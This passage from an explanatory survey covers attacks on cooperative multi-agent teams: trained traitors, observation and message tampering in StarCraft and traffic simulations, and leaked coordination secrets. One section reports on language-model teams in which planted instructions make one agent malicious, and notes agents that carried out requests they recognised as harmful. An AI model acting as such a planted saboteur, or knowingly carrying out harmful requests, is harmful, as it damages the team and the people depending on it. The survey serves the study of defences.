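The researchers therefore gave the traitors a bonus for pushing the team into unfamiliar positions. One neural network with fixed random weights turns the soldiers' positions into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict this list. The second network predicts poorly for positions it has rarely seen, so its error measures novelty. The bonus is the discounted change in this error. This is a form of potential-based reward shaping, which guides the traitors' learning without changing which policy is best for them.

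Before the traitors joined, teams trained with three different learning methods won nearly every six-against-six battle. Adding one traitor lowered the win rate for all three, and the traitor with the novelty bonus did the most damage. The bonus's advantage over the plain negative reward was clearest with two or more traitors. These traitors collided with the soldiers early on and then moved back and forth at the edge of the soldiers' view.

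The soldiers had never trained with an extra teammate, so some of the loss could come from unfamiliarity. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested extra members that stood still or moved at random. Both did less harm than the trained traitors, so the attack relies on more than the presence of an unfamiliar teammate. It also relies partly on physical obstruction, which a team of programs exchanging data would not face in this form.

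### Treating loyalty as unknown

The simplest defence is to train against bad teammates. In 2019 Shihui Li and colleagues introduced M3DDPG, a method in which each agent learns as if all the others were slightly changing their actions to hurt it. This keeps agents from trusting their teammates blindly, but it prepares them for everyone else turning hostile at once, which is very unlikely. If the assumed changes are large, the agents may never learn to cooperate.

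In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) instead treat each member's loyalty as unknown. In computer science, a "Byzantine" failure is one in which the faulty part can behave in any way, including the most harmful. In a Bayesian game, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1967, players have hidden types.

In this model, each member $i$ has a type $\theta^i$, set at the start of an episode, which is 0 if the member is loyal and 1 if it is hostile. The attacker replaces a hostile member's intended action with its own, and the team's reward depends on the actions actually taken. The attacker knows who is hostile, but the loyal members do not. A team of four with at most one hostile member has five possible combinations of types, since either nobody is hostile or one of the four is.

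A team can plan for the average of these possibilities, using its initial suspicion $p(\theta)$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_\theta p(\theta)\, \min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(\pi, \hat\pi).$$

Here $\pi$ is the loyal members' joint policy, $\hat\pi$ is the attacker's policy, and $V_\theta$ is the team's expected return given types $\theta$. Game theorists call this the *ex ante* view. Li and colleagues argue that most earlier defences amount to this, and that M3DDPG is the extreme case because it assigns all the probability to everyone being hostile.

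The paper's own method replaces $p(\theta)$ with $p(\theta \mid H)$, a member's suspicion after seeing the history $H$ of the episode so far. In this *ex interim* view, members start with the same suspicions but revise them as they watch their teammates.

### How suspicion changes a decision

Suppose a teammate is hostile with probability 10%. It then makes a move that hostile agents make 80% of the time and loyal ones 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is hostile is now

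$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.08}{0.17} \approx 47\%.$$

A hostile agent is much more likely than a loyal one to make this move, but loyal agents are so much more common that the teammate is still slightly more likely to be loyal.

Now suppose that relying on the teammate pays 10 if it is loyal and −10 if it is hostile, while acting alone always pays 4. If $p$ is the probability that it is hostile, relying on it pays

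$$10(1-p) - 10p = 10 - 20p$$

on average. This is more than 4 as long as $p$ is below 30%. At the initial 10%, relying pays 8 and is the better choice. At 47%, it pays only about 0.6, so the agent should act alone even though its teammate is probably loyal.

Three ways of planning give quite different results in this example:

| Plan | Loyal teammate | Hostile teammate | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
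| Assume that the teammate is hostile and act alone | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Use the initial suspicion and always rely on it | 10 | −10 | 8 |
| Watch one move, then decide | 9.4 | 1.2 | 8.58 |

Watching a teammate's behaviour helps most when the teammate is hostile. An agent that watches does slightly worse with a loyal teammate, because innocent moves sometimes look suspicious. An agent could earn the same 8.58 by planning in advance to rely on its teammate unless it makes the suspicious move. The gain comes from reacting to behaviour, and keeping track of suspicion is a practical way to do that.

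The calculation depends on how the attacker behaves, which the attacker can change. If the attacker makes the suspicious move less than about 39% of the time instead of 80%, seeing the move once no longer raises the agent's suspicion above 30%, and the agent keeps relying on the attacker. A good defence therefore requires training against an attacker that adapts.

### What the Bayesian model proves, and how it performed

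Li and colleagues assume that at most one member is hostile, that its type stays fixed for the whole episode, and that the loyal members' policies don't change after training. With finite sets of states, observations and actions, Li and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists whether the loyal members plan for the average case under their initial suspicions or update those suspicions during the episode. The equilibrium may require random choices, whereas a fully loyal team always has an optimal policy without them.

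They also prove that, as time goes to infinity, the updating policy does at least as well as the average one against the worst attacker, whichever member is hostile, because its beliefs about the members eventually converge to the truth. This holds only if the team initially gives every possibility some chance and the members' behaviour reveals their types. An attacker that acts exactly like a loyal member reveals nothing, but it also does no harm while acting that way. The result guarantees little about the early part of an episode, when the team is still learning whom to trust, and that part may take up most of a short battle.

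Agents cannot apply Bayes' rule exactly because they do not know each other's policies. Instead, a neural network with a memory estimates the suspicions from past observations. During training, it learns from the agents' true types. Half of the training episodes contain no attacker, and in the other half each member is equally likely to be the attacker. The attacker learns faster than the team, as in Liu and colleagues' two-agent method. The researchers prove that this kind of training converges under strong conditions, including that a stable equilibrium attracts the learners from any starting point. Raising the attacker's learning rate sometimes made training unstable, so they gave the attacker more rounds of training instead.

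They tested the method in three environments, training a new attacker against each member of the finished team in turn:

- In a matrix game, two agents play 100 rounds. In one state they score by choosing the same action, and in the other by choosing different ones. A hostile partner tries to spoil each round, as in matching pennies, so the best defence is to choose at random, which succeeds half the time.
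- In level-based foraging, four agents move around a grid and have to work together to collect food. The researchers switched off collisions so that the attacker could not simply block the others.
- In StarCraft, four soldiers fight three enemies. If one soldier is hostile, the fight is effectively three against three.

In all three environments, the method came close to the best reward possible under attack and matched an ideal version given the true types. With no attacker, it cooperated about as well as a standard method. Averaged over a wider range of disturbances, including members that act at random, its reward was higher than that of the other methods by about 6% in the matrix game and in foraging, and by 25% in StarCraft.

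The StarCraft battles also show how suspicion helps a team. In the team trained with M3DDPG, two soldiers followed the attacker away from the fight, leaving one to face three enemies. In the team that planned for the average, two damaged soldiers retreated when the attacker moved forward, apparently because they expected it to cover them. This exposed a third soldier, which the enemy killed at once. In the team that updated its suspicions, two damaged soldiers also retreated, but a healthy one moved forward to shield them, and the soldiers concentrated their fire.

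The comparison with M3DDPG is a little unfair, because that method was made for continuous actions, such as how hard to push, and the researchers had to adapt it to choosing between separate actions. The team that planned for the average is a better comparison, since it used the same learning method without the suspicion network.

Protection against one kind of disturbance may not carry over to another. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports 82,620 experiments with simulated robot hands, groups of drones, traffic lights and power grids. In some, every member followed a disturbed policy 10% of the time, while in others a single member did so 20% of the time. Teams that coped with disturbances to the whole group could still fail when only one member was affected, and teams that coped with disturbed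 actions could fail when a member's observations were wrong.

The same study found that letting all members share one network, a common way to speed up training, sometimes made teams more fragile. Better training settings alone improved robustness by about 35% on average, and they also helped methods designed for robustness. A new defence should therefore be compared with a well-tuned ordinary team, since almost any defence can look good against a poorly tuned one.

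### Attackers that wait

Assuming that types stay fixed makes an agent slow to notice when a loyal teammate is hijacked. In the earlier example, suppose the teammate makes ten normal moves in a row. A loyal agent makes a normal move 90% of the time and a hostile one 20%, so suspicion falls to about 3 in 100 million. If someone then hijacks the teammate, suspicion passes 30% only after eight suspicious moves in a row, and the agent keeps relying on the teammate until then. A model that allows types to change would give old evidence less weight, but the agent would also take longer to trust a loyal teammate.

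An attacker present from the start can also exploit this by behaving well until the stakes are high. In *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, Sun and Wang (2026) study what a team can learn about such a threat from experience. In their model, a central controller plans everyone's actions, and an unknown group of members can secretly replace their own planned actions. The controller observes its plan, the reward and the next state, but not what the members did.

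They distinguish the return that a policy has earned from the return it guarantees against the worst attack. For $K$ episodes, the total gap between the two is

$$D_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(m_k - W(\pi_k)\big),$$

where $m_k$ is the expected return in episode $k$ under the attacker's actual behaviour, and $W(\pi_k)$ is what the same policy would earn under the worst attack. If the attacker holds back, $m_k$ looks fine while $W(\pi_k)$ may be terrible.

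The controller cannot measure this gap. Suppose that relying on a teammate has paid 10 in every episode so far. A loyal teammate and a hostile one that is waiting to attack would both produce this record, so no amount of such data can distinguish the two. If the teammate is hostile, relying on it guarantees only −10, compared with 4 for acting alone. Sun and Wang prove more generally that, without further assumptions about the attacker, no learning method can use past outcomes alone to certify that a team is safe.

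Their positive result is more limited but still useful. They give a learning method that does not need to identify the hostile teammate. Whatever the attacker does, the method's average return approaches or exceeds the best return that any policy can guarantee. The result assumes that the controller can approximately solve a difficult planning problem in each episode.

Randomness can be essential to the team's defence when the attacker has to act without seeing the current plan, but it gives no advantage if the attacker sees the planned actions before it acts. In the matrix game, an attacker that sees them could spoil every round. A team that uses randomness as a defence should therefore keep its members from learning each other's choices too early, although this may make coordination harder.

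### Malicious members in teams of language models

Language models also increasingly work in teams, for example by dividing up a task or discussing an answer before they vote on it. An attacker can make one member malicious by planting instructions in its prompt or supplying a tampered model. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) placed malicious models in several kinds of multi-model systems. Performance fell by about 7% on reasoning tasks and 8% on safety tasks. Outside supervisors that removed or muted suspicious models restored about 95% of the original performance on average, but full resistance remains an open problem.

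Agents can identify a hostile teammate without recovering from the disruption it causes. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026), four language-model agents cooked together in a version of Overcooked, and hidden instructions made one of them disruptive. For each type of disruption, the others named the culprit in at least 88% of episodes, but they often failed to reorganise their work. Teams recovered best from disruptions that they could name and explain in a single message. This is only a correlation, and problems that are easy to explain may also be easy to work around.

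When Heo and colleagues told the agents to look harder for a culprit, the team coped better with the disruption that was hardest to diagnose. But when no member was disruptive, the same instruction cut the number of soups by 37.5%, because agents blamed each other for ordinary delays and interrupted each other's work. False alarms did much less harm in the example with the watched teammate, where they reduced the return from 10 to 9.4, so the harm from suspicion depends heavily on the task.

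Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, found that malicious agents reduced the team's success slightly more when they coordinated their arguments than when they acted separately. Their defence checks each sentence of a discussion for factual errors and adds up the checker's confidence in the errors it finds. If an agent's total is too high, the defence corrects its message and excludes its vote. The defence improved the team's success considerably, though part of the gain may come from the checker's own knowledge.

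This score resembles the suspicions in the Bayesian model, but it is based on one round of discussion at a time rather than the agent's whole history. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) instead keeps a running credibility score for each agent, but warns that defences may fail when most members are hostile. The team's structure also matters. In a 2025 study by Jen-Tse Huang and colleagues, cited by Heo and colleagues, teams with a hierarchy lost less accuracy to faulty members than teams of equals did.

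In teams of language-model agents, as in reinforcement learning, loyal members don't know whom to trust, and both trust and suspicion can hurt the team. The proofs from reinforcement learning don't carry over, because language-model agents usually haven't trained together to maximise one shared reward, and following a prompt is not the same as playing an equilibrium policy. Members may also do harm without being hostile. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on such teams, reports that agents sometimes recognised a request as harmful and carried it out anyway.

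Most malicious members in these language-model experiments follow written instructions, whereas the StarCraft traitors trained specifically against their teammates, so the measured losses may understate what a trained attacker could do. Language-model teams also have a defence that the StarCraft soldiers lack, because a checker can compare a member's statements with the facts. A soldier's move contains no claim to check, so its teammates can judge it only by what happens next.

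## How can an outsider harm a cooperative team without joining it?

An outsider can harm a cooperative team by tampering with what its members see, do or hear. Unlike a hijacker, who gives a member a new goal, an outsider leaves every member's policy unchanged, so the members still try to maximise the shared reward. They fail because they act on false information, or because the environment carries out actions they didn't choose.

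### How one false reading costs the whole team

Suppose an attacker adds a small change $\delta$ to agent $i$'s observation $o^i$. The agent responds to $o^i + \delta$ and may choose an action $\tilde a^i$ instead of its usual $a^i$. The next state then follows $P(s' \mid s, \tilde a^i, a^{-i})$, where $a^{-i}$ stands for the partners' actions. Although their sensors work perfectly, the partners have to continue from a state the team would normally have avoided, and they share the resulting loss.

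An outsider can harm a cooperative team even if every member works as hard as before. Suppose two soldiers face two enemies, each enemy can survive one hit but not two, and everyone fires once per step. If both soldiers shoot the same enemy, it dies after one step and the other dies after two, so the enemies fire three shots. If a false reading makes one soldier shoot the other enemy instead, both enemies survive until the end of the second step and fire four shots, a third more than before.

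### Early attacks on StarCraft teams

*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) is one of the first studies of such attacks. Its StarCraft team had two Stalkers and three Zealots and fought an enemy with the same units. The researchers trained the team with QMIX, a standard method in which each agent's network estimates the value of its possible actions. During training, a "mixing" network combines these estimates into a single value for the team, $Q^{tot}$. The attacker could change one Stalker's observations.

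A simple attack pushes the Stalker away from its preferred action towards any other action. This left the team winning 28.7% of its battles, whereas a Stalker that acted at random left it winning only 3.4%. Merely changing an agent's action often does little harm, so Lin and colleagues divided the attack into two steps:

1. Reinforcement learning finds the actions by the Stalker that would lower the team's reward most while the other four units keep their policies.
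2. The attacker searches for a change to the Stalker's observation that makes it choose such an action.

The second step was difficult because the observation contained only 96 numbers, and changing one often raised or lowered the estimated value of every action at once. The attacker therefore changed two numbers at a time, looking for pairs that raised the value of the desired action and lowered the values of the others. Lin and colleagues also made the first step less likely to choose actions with estimated values far below that of the Stalker's best action, since these were hard to induce.

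The attack reduced the team's average reward from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate from 98.9% to 0%, almost as much damage as controlling the Stalker directly. The observation contained 96 numbers, each between −1 and 1, and the changes to them added up to about 8.3 on average. The Stalker typically left its team, hid until the others were almost defeated, and then walked towards the enemy.

However, the team had already won almost no games when the same Stalker acted at random. The experiment therefore shows mainly that this team needed every unit's help to win. Researchers still use the same test. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, reports that its attack reduced reward more than an earlier method designed for cooperative teams.

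Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared QMIX with MAPPO, another common training method, which adjusts the policies directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Their observation test used the simple kind of attack, which makes an agent's preferred action look worse, and limited the change to 0.05 for each number. They played 32 battles for each result:

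| Battle | Training method | Wins without attack | Wins under attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Two Stalkers and three Zealots per side | QMIX | 31 | 3 |
| Two Stalkers and three Zealots per side | MAPPO | 32 | 21 |
| Eleven marines per side | QMIX | 32 | 0 |
| Eleven marines per side | MAPPO | 32 | 10 |

Guo and colleagues summarise this as a fall from 100% to below 15%, but in their figures only QMIX fell that far. MAPPO still won 66% of battles on one map and 31% on the other. The agents' own networks had the same structure under both methods, so Guo and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from training. In a separate test, they replaced one team member with a trained traitor, and both methods lost nearly every battle.

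### Attacking the helpers

When an attacker disrupts one agent at a time, the others can learn to help it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed an attack that also disrupts the helpers. Wolfpack changes actions instead of observations, in three stages:

1. The attacker picks a member at random and replaces its action with the one that lowers $Q^{tot}$ most.
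2. It estimates which teammates would respond most strongly. To do this, it calculates how a small learning update after the attack would change each teammate's preferences between actions.
3. For the next three steps, it replaces those teammates' actions too.

A further network predicts how the battle will continue, so that the attacker can start when it expects to do the most damage. Lee and colleagues also trained a defended team, which they call WALL, by letting it practise against Wolfpack. The average win rates over six StarCraft battles were:

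| Attack | Ordinary QMIX team | WALL team |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| Random | 78.6% | 95.9% |
| Earlier method that targets one agent at a time | 69.6% | 93.6% |
| Wolfpack | 39.4% | 93.4% |

The results varied widely between battles. With eight marines on each side, a single Wolfpack attack reduced the ordinary team's win rate from 97.6% to 11.4%. The attack targeted one marine and then three helpers, and replaced at most ten individual actions. With three Stalkers against three Zealots, the ordinary team still won 84.4% of its battles under attack.

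Wolfpack interferes with several agents at once, so part of its advantage over the earlier method may come from changing more actions. But it also did more damage than a version that chose the helpers and the timing at random, so the choice of which agents to disrupt, and when, matters too.

### Training for broken cooperation

WALL's protection turned out to be narrow when the same research group tested it against a different attack a year later. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, split a team into two groups and tried to stop each group from influencing the other. They measured this influence by the mutual information between one group's actions and what the other group sees and does.

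The attack zeroes out the parts of an agent's observation that depend most on the other group. It sometimes also replaces the smaller group's actions with those least connected to the other group's actions. In the two battles that Lee and colleagues examined closely, the replacement action was usually to retreat.

Their defence, IBAL, trains a team under this attack, with a new random split in each episode. Once the team wins often enough, the attacker may replace actions more often. The table shows win rates averaged over the same six types of battle. In the last row, the researchers disabled one randomly chosen unit.

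| Condition | Ordinary QMIX team | WALL team | IBAL team |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No attack | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Wolfpack | 40% | 92% | 86% |
| Interaction-breaking attack | 6% | 14% | 86% |
| One unit disabled | 25% | 38% | 80% |

With three marines on each side, the WALL team, which had trained against Wolfpack, won 83.3% of battles against Wolfpack but none against the new attack. The IBAL team did well against the new attack, as expected, since it had practised against it. Its results against Wolfpack and with a disabled unit are better evidence, because it had trained for neither. Although IBAL did somewhat worse than WALL against Wolfpack, practice against many kinds of broken cooperation seems to carry over better than practice against Wolfpack alone.

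### Attacks that need only observations

Wolfpack's attacker has to know a great deal about the team, but *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) assumes less knowledge. Its attacker records what the agents see and do, trains proxy agents to imitate them, and then uses the proxies to work out which changes to the agents' observations would lead to harmful actions.

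*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also presents an attack, called Misalign, that doesn't even need to record the actions. It relies on the fact that members of a team often see related things. If two robots watch the same moving target, for instance, one can partly predict what the other sees. The attacker trains a network $f$ to predict each agent's observation from those of the other agents, $o^{-i}$. The average error for $n$ agents is

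$$L(o) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\| f(o^{-i}) - o^i \right\|^2.$$

The attacker then makes small changes to the observations that increase this error. The agents' views become harder to reconcile, so two robots may chase the target in different places, or soldiers may disagree about which enemy is weakest. The attacker only assumes that agents with inconsistent views will coordinate badly, and never finds out which actions are harmful.

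Recordings of 5,000 time steps were enough for the main experiments, and 1,000 often worked about as well. In StarCraft, Misalign often did more damage than an attack that imitated the agents' policies, and in two of the six battles it came close to an attack with full knowledge of their networks. It still worked when the attacker could alter the observations of only half the agents. It was less effective when agents saw only their immediate surroundings, because their observations then had little in common.

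A second attack, called Hadamard, doesn't read the observations at all. It adds a fixed pattern to each agent's observation, and chooses the patterns to be as unrelated as possible. For four agents that each observe four numbers, the patterns could be

$$\varepsilon(1,1,1,1),\quad \varepsilon(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \varepsilon(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \varepsilon(1,-1,-1,1),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed. Any two of these patterns push half of the numbers in the same direction and half in opposite directions. In simulated warehouses, this consistently did more damage than random noise. In several StarCraft battles it was hardly better than noise.

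Both attacks can also delay a team without stopping it from finishing its task. In a grid world where agents collect food, Misalign made some episodes almost four times as long, though this took large changes to the observations. Some small changes made episodes slightly shorter. A delivery company would lose money if its robots took four times as long, but it would miss the problem if it counted only completed deliveries.

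### Changing the most influential messages

An outsider can also tamper with the messages that agents send each other. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen and colleagues consider an attacker that can intercept and alter some of the messages one agent receives. The attacker knows the victim's network, so it can calculate which messages would most affect the victim's choice if changed slightly, and it alters those. In 29 of 30 scenarios, this did about as much damage as altering messages chosen at random, or more.

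The damage depended heavily on how the team communicated. In a traffic simulation with up to 20 cars and four junctions, cars that shared their raw observations averaged 0.14 collisions per episode without an attack and 18 when the attacker intervened in about half the time steps. In a second version, the cars learned which messages to send, choosing each from a set of four. None of the attacks raised their average above 0.67 collisions.

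The small vocabulary also allows a simple defence, which Standen and colleagues proposed but did not test. The receiver would replace each incoming message with the nearest valid one. The four valid messages were pairs of numbers at the corners of a square with sides of length 2, and the attacker could move a message by a distance of at most 1. The defence would therefore undo every such change, except one that landed exactly halfway between two corners. The attacker would have to replace whole messages instead.

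The timing of the attack also mattered. In the version with raw observations, attacks timed by one older rule changed the victim's action every time, but collisions stayed below 0.2 per episode, evidently because the rule selected moments when the car's decision made little difference. In a navigation task, some attacks even increased the team's reward, so the agents had not learned the best policy.

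### What each attacker must know and control

| Attack | What the attacker must know | What it must control |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step attack by Lin and colleagues | How the team responds in the environment or a simulator, and the victim's network and current observation | One member's observations |
| Observation test by Guo and colleagues | The agents' networks and current observations | The agents' observations |
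| Wolfpack | The full state, everyone's intended actions and the team's value function | Any member's actions, for a few steps |
| Interaction-breaking attack | Enough recorded observations and actions to estimate influence, and the current ones | The observations and some of the actions |
| Imitation with proxy agents | Recorded observations and actions | The agents' observations |
| Misalign | Recorded and current observations | The observations of about half the team or more |
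| Hadamard | The number of agents, and the size and range of their observations | The agents' observations |
| Influential messages | The victim's network and incoming messages | Some messages to one member |

An attack that needs less knowledge of the agents can still be harder to carry out, because it may need access to more of their sensors. Lin and colleagues' attacker has to know one agent in detail, but can leave the other agents' sensors alone. Misalign's attacker knows nothing about the networks, but has to read and alter many observations at once. If the agents are robots spread across a warehouse, access to half of their sensors may be harder to get than a copy of one robot's network. If all the sensor data passes through one server, breaking into that server might be enough for Misalign's attacker.

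### When full access is realistic

An attacker can realistically know a team's networks if the developer has published them or an insider leaks them. A buyer may also be able to copy the network from a robot on general sale. One robot could be enough, because developers who train teams with QMIX often use the same network for every member, as Guo and colleagues did. But the robot would not contain $Q^{tot}$, since the mixing network is needed only in training. Wolfpack's attacker would therefore also need files from the developer, as well as a live view of the whole environment.

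An attacker who has a copy of a robot's network, but can influence the real robot only from outside, may find it simplest to mislead the robot's sensors, for example by broadcasting a false GPS signal. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks* compares Hadamard to this kind of sensor spoofing, and Misalign to intercepting data on its way to the receiver.

But many of the simulated attacks require much finer control than a false GPS signal would give. Lin and colleagues' attacker reads the Stalker's true observation at every step and changes selected numbers in it, possibly including a teammate's health. On a real robot, the attacker would probably have to sit between the sensors and the network, where it could also cut off the data.

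An attacker who can replace a robot's actions can usually stop the robot, and the results with disabled units suggest that this would work well. Ordinary QMIX teams won 25% of battles with one unit disabled, compared with 40% under the Wolfpack attack. The comparison is uneven because the disabled unit was missing for the whole battle, while Wolfpack intervened for only a few steps. But disabling a unit required no knowledge of any network, and in the battle with two Stalkers and three Zealots, it left the ordinary team with no wins.

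A subtle attack makes more sense if the attacker wants to avoid detection. A stopped robot is easy to notice, whereas the soldiers in Guo and colleagues' observation test seemed to fight almost normally and still lost. But most of these experiments only limit the size or number of changes, on the assumption that smaller or rarer changes are harder to notice. They don't show whether a real monitoring system would miss them.

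Developers have full access to their own systems, so they can test them for weaknesses with strong attacks. Standen and colleagues therefore assume a powerful attacker, to explore the worst case. Such a test can show how badly a team may fail, but not how likely an outsider is to cause that failure.

### How partners absorb the damage

Partners can also repair some of the harm, because they respond to the new state as well. Take the earlier example of two robots that push an object with an ideal total force of 1, and ignore the cost of effort. The shared reward is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(a_1 + a_2 - 1)^2$, and each robot normally pushes with a force of 0.5. Now suppose that a false reading makes one robot push with only 0.2. The result depends on its partner:

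| Partner's response | Total force | Shared reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Makes up the difference and pushes with 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Keeps pushing with 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.045 |
| Copies the misled robot and pushes with 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.18 |

A partner that compensates for the mistake eliminates the loss, while one that copies the mistake makes the loss four times as large. Copying may have worked well in training, when both robots always had correct readings.

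Training under attack can teach partners to compensate. In the battle with eight marines per side, a healthier IBAL soldier moved forward to hold the line when another became vulnerable. In another battle, the attack drove away the aircraft that heals the soldiers, so wounded soldiers followed it, waited for treatment and returned to the fight. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies attacks on safety limits, also notes that the responses of unaffected agents may offset an attack on one member. A test that examines only the misled agent can therefore overestimate or underestimate the harm to the team.

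The task also determines how much partners can make up for one agent's mistakes. In one of Standen and colleagues' environments, three agents hunt six prey. Even when the attacker intervened in about three quarters of the time steps, the team caught about 4 prey on average, compared with 4.7 without an attack. The other hunters could carry on while one made mistakes. At a road junction, one car's mistake can immediately cause a collision that the other cars cannot undo.

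A team also needs some spare capacity to compensate for the loss of a unit. With one unit disabled, the ordinary QMIX team won 81% of battles that began nine against nine, but none that began three against three. IBAL raised the first figure to 99% but the second only to 25%, since two marines can rarely beat three however well they cooperate.

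## What new threats appear when teams compete?

A team in a contest faces an open opponent that gains from the team's losses, and it may also have a traitor among its members. Unlike a purely cooperative task, a contest also makes the team's secret coordination a target, because the opponent can profit from knowing the team's plan and a traitor can leak it to them.

### The price of a leaked secret

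Suppose two teammates play against one opponent. All three choose heads or tails at the same time, and the team wins 1 point from the opponent if both teammates pick the same side and the opponent picks the other. Otherwise nobody scores.

Suppose a team of two earns 1 point when both teammates pick the same side of a coin and their opponent picks the other side. If the teammates follow a shared coin toss that the opponent can't see, they always agree, and the opponent picks the other side half the time, so the team earns 1/2 point per round on average. If each teammate tosses a separate coin, they agree only half the time and the team earns 1/4. But if the opponent can see the shared toss, it copies the coin and the team never scores.

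| Team's plan | Opponent cannot see the shared coin | Opponent sees the shared coin |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both follow the shared coin | 1/2 | 0 |
| Each tosses its own coin | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Secrecy is therefore worth 1/4 of a point per round, because a team that knows about a leak can switch to separate coins. If the team doesn't notice the leak, its earnings fall by 1/2 a point per round. If the opponent sees the coin in a fraction $e$ of the rounds, the team earns $(1-e)/2$ per round by following the coin, which is more than it would earn with separate coins as long as $e$ is below one half.

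A team will soon notice an opponent that uses the leak in every round, since a team with a secure coin has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of going ten rounds without scoring. An eavesdropper that uses the leak in only one round out of five is harder to detect. The team then scores about 40 points in 100 rounds instead of 50, and bad luck alone produces a score that low about 3% of the time. Tampering by showing the teammates opposite results also reduces their score to zero, but it is easier to notice because they can see afterwards that they disagreed in every round.

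A traitor can leak the coin's result to the opponent and otherwise play exactly as agreed. Bayesian suspicion based on a teammate's moves can't detect this, because the traitor makes the same moves as a loyal member. Separate coins don't help either if the traitor and the opponent agree to choose the same side, since the team can then never score.

Team members may also value outcomes differently without being traitors. *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players* (2025) studies such teams and proposes joint plans that form a correlated equilibrium within the team, which means that no member gains by ignoring its assigned action, given the adversary's strategy. Members may still have an incentive to sell the plan to the adversary.

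### What a team can guarantee

In the coin game, 1/4 is the most that the team can guarantee without a shared coin. The general concept behind this number is the team-maxmin equilibrium, which von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced for a team that faces a single adversary. The members may agree on their policies in advance, but each makes its random choices independently, and the adversary may know the policies. If $V$ is the team's expected return, $\pi^1, \dots, \pi^n$ are the members' policies and $\pi^\alpha$ is the adversary's, the team can guarantee

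$$\max_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^n}\;\min_{\pi^\alpha}\; V(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^n,\pi^\alpha).$$

In the coin game, the teammates choose heads with probabilities $p$ and $q$. The team earns $pq$ if the opponent chooses tails and $(1-p)(1-q)$ if the opponent chooses heads, so the opponent picks whichever side gives the team less. The team does best by setting both probabilities to one half, which earns it 1/4.

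The minimax theorem fails here. Farina (2021) shows this in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, using the same game with the labels on the opponent's coin swapped. If the opponent commits first, its best policy is to flip a fair coin, and the teammates can then both choose heads and earn 1/2. If the team commits first, it can guarantee only 1/4. With a secret shared coin, the team can guarantee 1/2 whichever side commits first, because it then acts like a single player in a two-player zero-sum game, and the theorem applies again.

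According to *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (2023), von Stengel and Koller proved that every team strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff is part of a Nash equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium is better for the team. This guaranteed payoff is also unique. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) presents that as an advantage over general games, where players may not know which of several equilibria to expect.

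Other equilibria can be much worse. Suppose two teammates and an opponent each choose one of three boxes, and the team scores 1 only if all three choose the same box. If the teammates always choose boxes A and B and the opponent always chooses C, the team scores nothing, and no player can do better by switching boxes alone. The team could guarantee an average of 1/9 if each teammate chose at random, and 1/3 if they secretly agreed on a random box. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) proves that the ratio between the team's scores in the best and worst equilibria can be infinite, even with two teammates, one adversary and two actions each.

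Basilico and colleagues also measure what a team loses if it cannot coordinate its random choices. Their "price of uncorrelation" is the team's guaranteed payoff with a secret joint plan divided by its guaranteed payoff with independent choices. With $n$ players in total, including the adversary, and $m$ actions each, it is at most

$$m^{\,n-2}.$$

In the coin game this limit is 2, exactly the ratio of 1/2 to 1/4. If four teammates all had to agree, they would still earn 1/2 with the secret coin but only 1/16 with separate coins, so the ratio would be 8. Large teams can therefore depend much more on secrecy than small ones. In some games, however, the ratio is 1, so a secret doesn't help the team.

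How a team coordinates also determines what an eavesdropper has to steal. Farina compares three levels of communication:

| Communication within the team | Team's payoff | Difficulty of finding the best plan | What an eavesdropper could target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Very hard | Each member's own random choices |
| Only before play | Higher | Sometimes hard | The joint plan and the random seed |
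| Private messages during play | Highest | Solvable in polynomial time | The communication channel |

Farina compares planning before play to a stack of envelopes, each containing a complete plan for every team member. The team secretly draws one just before the game. The members don't have to meet for the draw, because they can feed a shared signal, such as the time on a common clock, into a random number generator. But an opponent who knows the plans and the generator can read the same clock and work out which plan was drawn, so a team under attack would need a secret seed.

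A team with a shared plan still differs from a single player because its members may have different information. Bridge partners, for example, can agree on a bidding system before play, but each sees only their own cards when bidding. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) defines separate solution concepts for the different ways a team can coordinate in games where players make several moves in turn.

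### Finding an equilibrium for a team

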